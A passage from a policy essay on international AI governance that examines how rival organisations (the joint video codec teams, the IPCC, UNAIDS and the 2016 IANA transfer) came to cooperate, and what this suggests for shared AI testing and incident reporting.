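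But those principles were general and voluntary, and the Compact may have to be too. The G20 works by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block any sentence it disliked. Incident disclosure may have the best chance of agreement, because G7 leaders discussed incident sharing in Évian and in September the heads of three AI companies asked the UN Security Council for better disclosure. Independent checks would be much harder to agree on, because each government would want to know who was carrying them out.

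The Compact would also add to a crowded 2027, when Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva and the UN Dialogue meets in New York in May. If British officials ask for a new set of incident reports or a new group of evaluators, they will duplicate work the OECD and the institutes' network already do. They could avoid this by asking G20 leaders to endorse the OECD's definitions of incidents and the network's testing guidance. China would then have to decide whether to accept test methods from a network it doesn't belong to.

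## Which conditions turned rival bodies into partners?

China would probably accept shared methods for testing AI more readily if its own experts had helped write them. Rival organisations have sometimes solved similar problems by working together. ITU-T and ISO/IEC write video standards jointly, two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and six set up a joint programme on AIDS. In 2016 the US government gave up its oversight of the Internet's names and addresses, under a plan that the organisations relying on them had agreed. All of this cooperation lasted, but it had drawbacks, and some of the conditions that seem to explain it were also present in disputes that ended badly.

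### One draft for two standards bodies

A video codec compresses video and then rebuilds the picture for the viewer, so the sender and the receiver need the same one. By 2001, two groups of experts had been writing codec standards for years. ITU-T's Video Coding Experts Group worked mainly for telecommunications companies, while the Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG) of ISO/IEC was closer to broadcasting and home video. *RF Licensing and the Codec Wars* (Contreras, 2023) shows that the two groups had shared a standard in 1994. They later developed separate ones.

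In 2001 MPEG tested proposals for a new codec, and ITU-T's draft did best. MPEG could have pursued a draft of its own, but its *Liaison Statement to ITU-T SG 16 regarding the Joint Video Team* (2001) reported the preliminary results to ITU-T and suggested changes to the terms ITU-T had offered for a joint team. At an ITU meeting that September, ITU-T's experts called for a single master document with one editor because they worried that the two bodies' texts would diverge.

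The groups met side by side in Pattaya, Thailand, that December. They formed the Joint Video Team at six in the evening on 5 December, and it started work the same night, according to the Joint Video Team's meeting report. Sullivan (2001), in *Terms of Reference for Joint Video Team Work*, set out its rules:

- The two bodies appointed the chair together, and each supplied a deputy.
- Anyone entitled to attend either body's meetings could take part on equal terms.
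- Members had to send all proposals for the new codec to the joint team.
- There was one draft and one set of reference software, each with a single editor.
- If the two bodies' policies conflicted on something the terms didn't cover, the chair decided, based on the experts' consensus.
- The team would dissolve once both bodies had approved the standard. Either body could end it earlier if something unexpected happened.

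Technical arguments were also easier to settle than in many standards groups. The team formally adopted a method only after its proposer supplied working software, and its policy was to confirm results independently under common test conditions. Members could compare methods by picture quality and the amount of data used. They aimed to halve the data that either body's best earlier standard needed.

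The team avoided one possible turf battle by leaving the format for sending its video in Internet packets to the IETF. MPEG wrote to the IETF about this the same month in its *Liaison Letter to IETF regarding JVT Video Packetization* (2001).

The team finished the first version of its standard, H.264, in May 2003, about three months later than planned. Telecommunications, broadcasting and storage companies adopted it widely, according to ITU's *Joint Video Team (JVT)*. The two bodies used joint teams again for HEVC, completed in 2013, and VVC, completed in 2020.

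They had much less success with patents. The team wanted a basic version of H.264 that anyone could use without paying royalties, but didn't get it. Most product makers could at least buy a licence from a single patent pool, a group of companies that license their patents together, for about $0.20 per device. For HEVC, patent owners split into three pools. Managing IP's *Patent pool pricing doubts delayed HD video tech rollout says general counsel* lists Apple and Canon in one, Dolby and Warner Bros in another, and Ericsson, Qualcomm and Sony in a third. Samsung was in two.

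Streaming Media reports an estimate by Unified Patents that the three pools together would charge at least $2.07 per device, more than ten times the H.264 rate. Unified Patents challenges patents on behalf of companies that might have to pay for them, so it had a reason to make the charges look excessive. But licensing did deter some customers. IPWatchdog's *HEVC Royalty Stacking and Uncertainty Threaten VVC Adoption* (2021) says the multiple pools hampered HEVC and prompted the industry to develop cheaper rivals.

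The most important rival came from the Alliance for Open Media, a group of technology companies that launched in September 2015 to produce a royalty-free codec, AV1. Three months later, one of the HEVC patent pools capped each company's royalties, though Streaming Media cautions that the timing doesn't prove the alliance caused this. MPEG also published a codec without ITU-T in 2020, the same year as VVC. Contreras links that codec to Huawei, Samsung and Qualcomm.

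ITU-T and ISO/IEC seem to have cooperated about as well on HEVC as on H.264. Under their patent policies, they asked companies whether they would license on reasonable terms, but let the companies set the price. So the two bodies could agree fully on a standard and still not prevent the market from splitting.

### How two UN agencies came to share the climate panel

In 1985, scientists at a conference in Villach, Austria, concluded that the coming century could bring more warming than people had ever experienced. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and a non-governmental federation of scientific unions organised the conference. UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, had recently helped governments agree on an ozone convention and now wanted one on climate. According to Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, the WMO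 and the US government reportedly tried to stop Tolba from "capturing" climate as well.

The three organisers' first joint body failed. In 1986 they set up an advisory group of six experts, two from each organisation. The experts were eminent, but the group had no budget, no set list of subjects and no duty to report to governments. One observer compared its members to private consultants to the heads of the three organisations.

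US officials disagreed about how to answer Tolba's call for a treaty. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea but wanted governments to take part in an assessment first. The Department of Energy, which had been competing with the Villach organisers for some of the same scientists, objected that government officials hadn't prepared the Villach report. The White House thought the evidence was too weak to justify expensive policies. They compromised by proposing an assessment run by governments, which could prepare the way for a treaty or delay one.

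*Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter on the IPCC's early history, suggests that the US probably also wanted more control. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* adds that the Reagan administration feared further strong statements from independent scientists and was wary of letting any UN body take charge.

Joint sponsorship suited most of the parties. The WMO knew about the atmosphere but too little about how governments could respond to warming, so it needed UNEP. The US could accept UNEP as long as its head, Tolba, didn't run the panel alone. The IPCC first met in November 1988, with both agencies as sponsors and a small secretariat. It had three working groups: one on the science, chaired by Britain; one on the effects of warming, chaired by the Soviet Union; and one on possible responses, chaired by the US. Tolba had suggested these groups in an opening speech, so UNEP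 still had a lot of influence.

The panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention in 1992. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations, told Agrawala that the panel had educated many officials and made them more willing to negotiate. Participation also widened quickly, with 14 countries from outside the OECD attending the first full session and 98 attending a session in 1995. The American Institute of Physics credits the panel's later findings with driving the pledges governments made in Paris in 2015.

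Governments' involvement made the reports harder to ignore, but slower to produce and more cautious. They approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Oil producers tend to want more emphasis on uncertainty, and low-lying island states want stronger warnings. A British diplomat recalled a session in 1990 that ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other. In July 1995 governments refused to approve a working group's report, probably because one chapter valued a life in rich countries at $1.5 million and a life in developing countries at $150,000.

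Agrawala, who had worked for one of the panel's working groups, suggested letting a large majority approve the summaries, so that one or two governments couldn't delay them. That might have sped up approval, but it would have let outvoted governments dismiss the result.

Founding the panel may have delayed a treaty. Agrawala thinks the scientific case for a basic convention may already have been strong enough in 1985. But unlike with ozone, no group of influential governments supported one then, so Tolba would probably have struggled to get a treaty even if the two agencies had agreed.

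### A joint programme on AIDS

The World Health Organization (WHO) began a special programme on AIDS around 1986, about five years after doctors first described the disease. WHO's Director-General had at first thought AIDS was a problem only for rich countries. The programme's staff in Geneva had to deal with powerful regional directors, who answered to the health ministers who elected them. Other UN agencies began their own work on education and condom distribution, and soon competed with WHO for money.

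In an oral history (Piot and Harden, 2009), Peter Piot, who became the first head of the Joint UN Programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS), says the UN agencies were "spending more time fighting each other than doing something about AIDS". The governments that paid for much of the work, especially the Nordic ones, lost patience. A member of an early AIDS task force recalls in Health Policy Watch that a tour of affected countries convinced the group that the agencies couldn't carry on as before. The task force's findings led to a UN resolution in 1994 and the opening of UNAIDS in January 1996.

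UNAIDS started with six sponsors: WHO, UNICEF, UNESCO, the World Bank and the UN agencies for development and population. It had its own secretariat and a board that included governments and people from AIDS organisations, though only governments could vote.

The agencies kept fighting after they had agreed to share the work. According to Piot, their heads began discussing limits on the new secretariat ten minutes after choosing him to lead it. They wanted him to report to them, but he wanted to report to governments and to hire staff without the agencies' approval. He was ready to resign over both points. The Australian ambassador who chaired the UN's Economic and Social Council backed Piot and told the agencies that their plan was unacceptable.

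The agencies lent some staff, but Piot describes them as "more spies" than helpers. Among the donors, Britain wanted a centre of expertise with no staff in individual countries, while the US wanted country offices that would run programmes. Donors pressed developing countries to vote for a budget of about $40 million over two years, although Piot had asked for $140 million. He again threatened to resign, and got most governments to support the larger budget.

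This account comes from the side that won these fights, and WHO officials would probably tell it differently. But an independent working group later found that some of the same problems remained. The group (Levine, Woods and colleagues, 2009, *UNAIDS*) praised the programme for drawing attention and money to the epidemic, and wanted to keep it. It also found that coordination within the UN and with donors was still a "key challenge", 13 years after governments had set up UNAIDS to improve it. By then the secretariat had about 900 employees and more than 80 country offices.

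UNAIDS clearly improved the figures on HIV. WHO had relied mostly on governments' reports, and some governments didn't want to admit they had an epidemic. UNAIDS combined published surveys from many sources, including a US Census Bureau database that WHO hadn't wanted to use. Some estimates were still wrong. India's, for example, was too high because most of the data came from cities.

In 2025 the UN Secretary-General proposed closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026 to save money, but on 26 October 2026 its board voted unanimously to keep it (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). UNAIDS had already cut its staff from 608 to 294, and will now become a smaller hub while its sponsors do more of the technical work (Cullinan, *UNAIDS Board Rejects 'Sunsetting', Opting Instead For Transformation*, 2026). This arrangement is closer to what the agencies wanted in 1995. The vote suggests that a joint programme can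 be hard to close, because its staff, the countries it helps and the campaigners on its board all have reasons to defend it.

### The 2016 Internet transfer

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the master lists that prevent two parts of the Internet from using the same name or number. These lists cover the top level of the domain name system, large blocks of Internet addresses, and the numbers that protocols use, including the one at the centre of the MPLS dispute. ICANN ran IANA under a contract with the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. That contract gave the US the oversight that other governments had objected to in Geneva and Tunis.

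In March 2014 the NTIA announced that it would give up its role if ICANN and the other users of IANA could agree on a replacement. The plan had to have broad support, keep the system secure and open, and satisfy IANA's customers. The NTIA also ruled out any replacement led by governments. It could wait for a plan it liked, because the contract was due to expire in September 2016 but the NTIA could extend it until September 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*.

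The users of each set of lists wrote their own proposal, and a coordinating group combined the three. The domain-name proposal was by far the hardest, according to *The IANA Stewardship Transition*, because it had to create new ways to hold ICANN accountable. ICANN submitted the combined plan in March 2016, and US oversight ended on 1 October, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*.

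IANA's customers now supervise it through contracts and performance targets, and the wider community can enforce some powers against ICANN's board, as the NTIA explained. Governments can advise ICANN, but its bylaws are meant to stop any group of them from gaining too much influence, according to Mondaq.

The customers also took precautions in case they ever wanted a different operator. Crepin-Leblond (2026) describes agreements that gave IANA's brand to the IETF Trust, which holds property for the engineers, and kept the brand separate from the job of running the lists. If ICANN did the job badly, another organisation could in principle take over under the same name. That makes the operator easier to replace, though leaving the shared lists would still be very disruptive.

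The lists have continued to work. A five-year review in Lawfare calls the technical survival of the naming system an important success. According to CADE's *Review finds IANA numbering services met performance targets in 2025*, IANA's address services performed well except for one, which met its targets 80% of the time. Nobody commented during the public consultation. Users may have been satisfied, or few people may follow such reviews.

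The transfer took more than two years to negotiate and left a complicated system of reviews, including the periodic check described in ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*. More importantly, it didn't satisfy governments that wanted a larger role for themselves or the ITU, and some were still pressing for one in Doha ten years later. The transfer is therefore a better example of existing partners agreeing on new rules than of rivals becoming partners.

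### Testing six conditions

The table compares these four cases with two failures: the 2008 agreement on MPLS, which broke down in less than three years, and the Dubai conference, where a vote helped split the ITU's members over a treaty. If a condition was present in a failure, it can't be enough on its own to turn rivals into partners. Many of the entries are judgement calls.

| Condition | Video teams | IPCC | UNAIDS | 2016 transfer | MPLS agreement (failed) | Dubai (failed) | Present in a failure? |
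|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product neither side can finish alone | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | **Partly** |
| The same experts in both bodies | Yes | Some | Few | Yes | Yes | Few | **Yes** |
| A prior rule on whose process is final | Yes | Yes | Only after a fight | Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| Something one side controls that makes leaving costly | Weak | Weak | Donors' money | US contract and shared lists | The IETF's registry | No | **Yes** |
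| Joint ownership with a separate secretariat | Joint ownership only | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Leading states that want a result | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Divided | Divided | No |

Shared experts probably help, but they can't preserve an agreement when their employers want different things. Engineers on opposite sides of the MPLS dispute worked together, but that didn't prevent the split. In the early 2000s, the video experts' employers mostly wanted one codec, but by 2015 some of the companies that used HEVC found it cheaper to develop another.

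The success of a rule on whose process is final also depends on what the losing side has to give up. ITU-T was a partner in two arrangements that differed in this respect. Under the MPLS agreement, it had to stop developing its own protocol and use whatever the IETF produced. In the video team, ITU-T and its partner both took part in every decision and both published the result, so ITU-T's members had less reason to look for a way out.

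The timing also differed. ITU-T and MPEG agreed to work together while the new codec was still a draft. By the time of the MPLS vote, some operators had already installed thousands of machines with the tools they wanted ITU-T to approve. UNAIDS also began after the agencies had built up staff and programmes, and its first years were the most bitter of the four successes. This suggests a seventh condition, that bodies should agree before either has much to lose by changing its plans.

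Control over something the other side needed had a more limited effect. The IETF controlled a registry, but that didn't save the wider MPLS agreement. In the 2016 transfer, the US used its contract to reject an intergovernmental solution and get the other parties to write a detailed plan. If the US had changed its mind, it could have used the same power to keep the old arrangement in place for years.

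The last two conditions look better because no failed case fully met either of them. But joint ownership isn't enough, since three organisations also owned the climate advisory group of 1986. Unlike the IPCC, that group had no secretariat, no government members and a less clear task. It also matters whether a secretariat is really separate. Piot could hire people and report to governments, whereas the three bodies that form the UN's joint secretariat for AI also run their own programmes.

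The condition about leading states is circular if the only evidence that they wanted a result is that it happened. In some cases there is earlier evidence. The US set out its terms for the Internet transfer two years in advance, and proposed an intergovernmental climate assessment before anyone knew whether it would work. But a government's aims can be quite narrow. The US wanted a climate assessment, and part of its government hoped the assessment would postpone a treaty. Donors wanted a joint AIDS programme but offered less than a third of the money its head thought necessary.

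### Why four successes can mislead

People remember these arrangements because they produced something. Historians rarely write about joint committees that dissolved after two meetings, though those committees may have had most of the same conditions.

Suppose that 80% of joint projects have shared experts, and that sharing experts has no effect on whether a project succeeds. Someone who picks four successful projects at random still has about an 82% chance of finding shared experts in at least three of them. Shared experts would look important even though failed projects had them just as often.

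The two failures in the table help only a little. Six conditions that can each be present or absent make 64 possible combinations, and the table has only six cases. The table can show that some conditions aren't enough on their own, but it can't show which combinations work.

Comparative research can be more informative if it includes organisations that didn't cooperate. In *Pool or Duel?* (2021), the political scientist Richard Clark did this for development organisations and found that they were more likely to fund projects together when their leading member states were politically aligned. This fits the importance of leading states in the climate, AIDS and Internet cases, and Liu's finding that international officials tend to choose new subjects that a powerful member values. But funding a road together is different from agreeing on a safety rule, so the results may not fully apply to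 AI safety.

In *The Power of Dependence* (2015), Michael Harsch attributes cooperation between NATO and the UN in conflicts including those in Bosnia and Kosovo largely to their need for each other's resources. The WMO and UNEP fit this pattern better than the UNAIDS sponsors, which donors had to push together because each could have continued its own AIDS programme.

Clark's finding is discouraging for cooperation between the most prominent new AI bodies. The US is the most powerful member of the institutes' network, China is the most powerful member of WAICO, and the two governments aren't politically aligned. They may still want the same result on a particular danger, as the US and the Soviet Union sometimes did. The Soviet Union chaired one of the IPCC's first working groups before the Cold War ended.

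### What secretariats can do without governments

Staff and expert committees can create several of the conditions themselves. The managers of the two groups worked out the video team's rules together, and the groups' parent committees approved them, without any minister having to negotiate a treaty. Officials can also exchange early drafts, hold meetings in the same place, appoint one editor and agree that only one group will accept proposals.

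Staff on loan can sometimes influence major decisions. N. Sundararaman, a US government scientist on loan to the WMO, helped draft the 1987 resolution that led to the IPCC, and later became the panel's first secretary. Sundararaman had worked on a broad US assessment in the 1970s and urged former colleagues in Washington to make the IPCC's equally broad. This is probably part of why the panel studies the effects of warming and possible responses as well as the science.

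Only governments can change an intergovernmental body's mandate, decide whom its head answers to or guarantee it enough money. Peter Piot, the first head of UNAIDS, could threaten to resign, but he needed governments to overrule the UN agencies and approve the budget. ICANN and its partners could write a plan for running IANA, but only the US government could let its contract with ICANN expire.

Companies also control some of the conditions. ITU-T and ISO/IEC couldn't make patent owners join a single pool, and the IETF couldn't make operators replace equipment that already worked. AI developers have similar power over tests of advanced models, because they hold the models and know the most about how they built them.

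For AI, a shared format for reporting tests or a common set of incident codes could start the same way, with one draft and one editor. Either would need technical staff and some goodwill from member states, but not a new treaty. A team of American and Chinese experts could also compare test methods on openly released models, if their governments allowed it. Testing each other's most capable unreleased models would be much harder, because both governments and the developers would have to agree to grant access.
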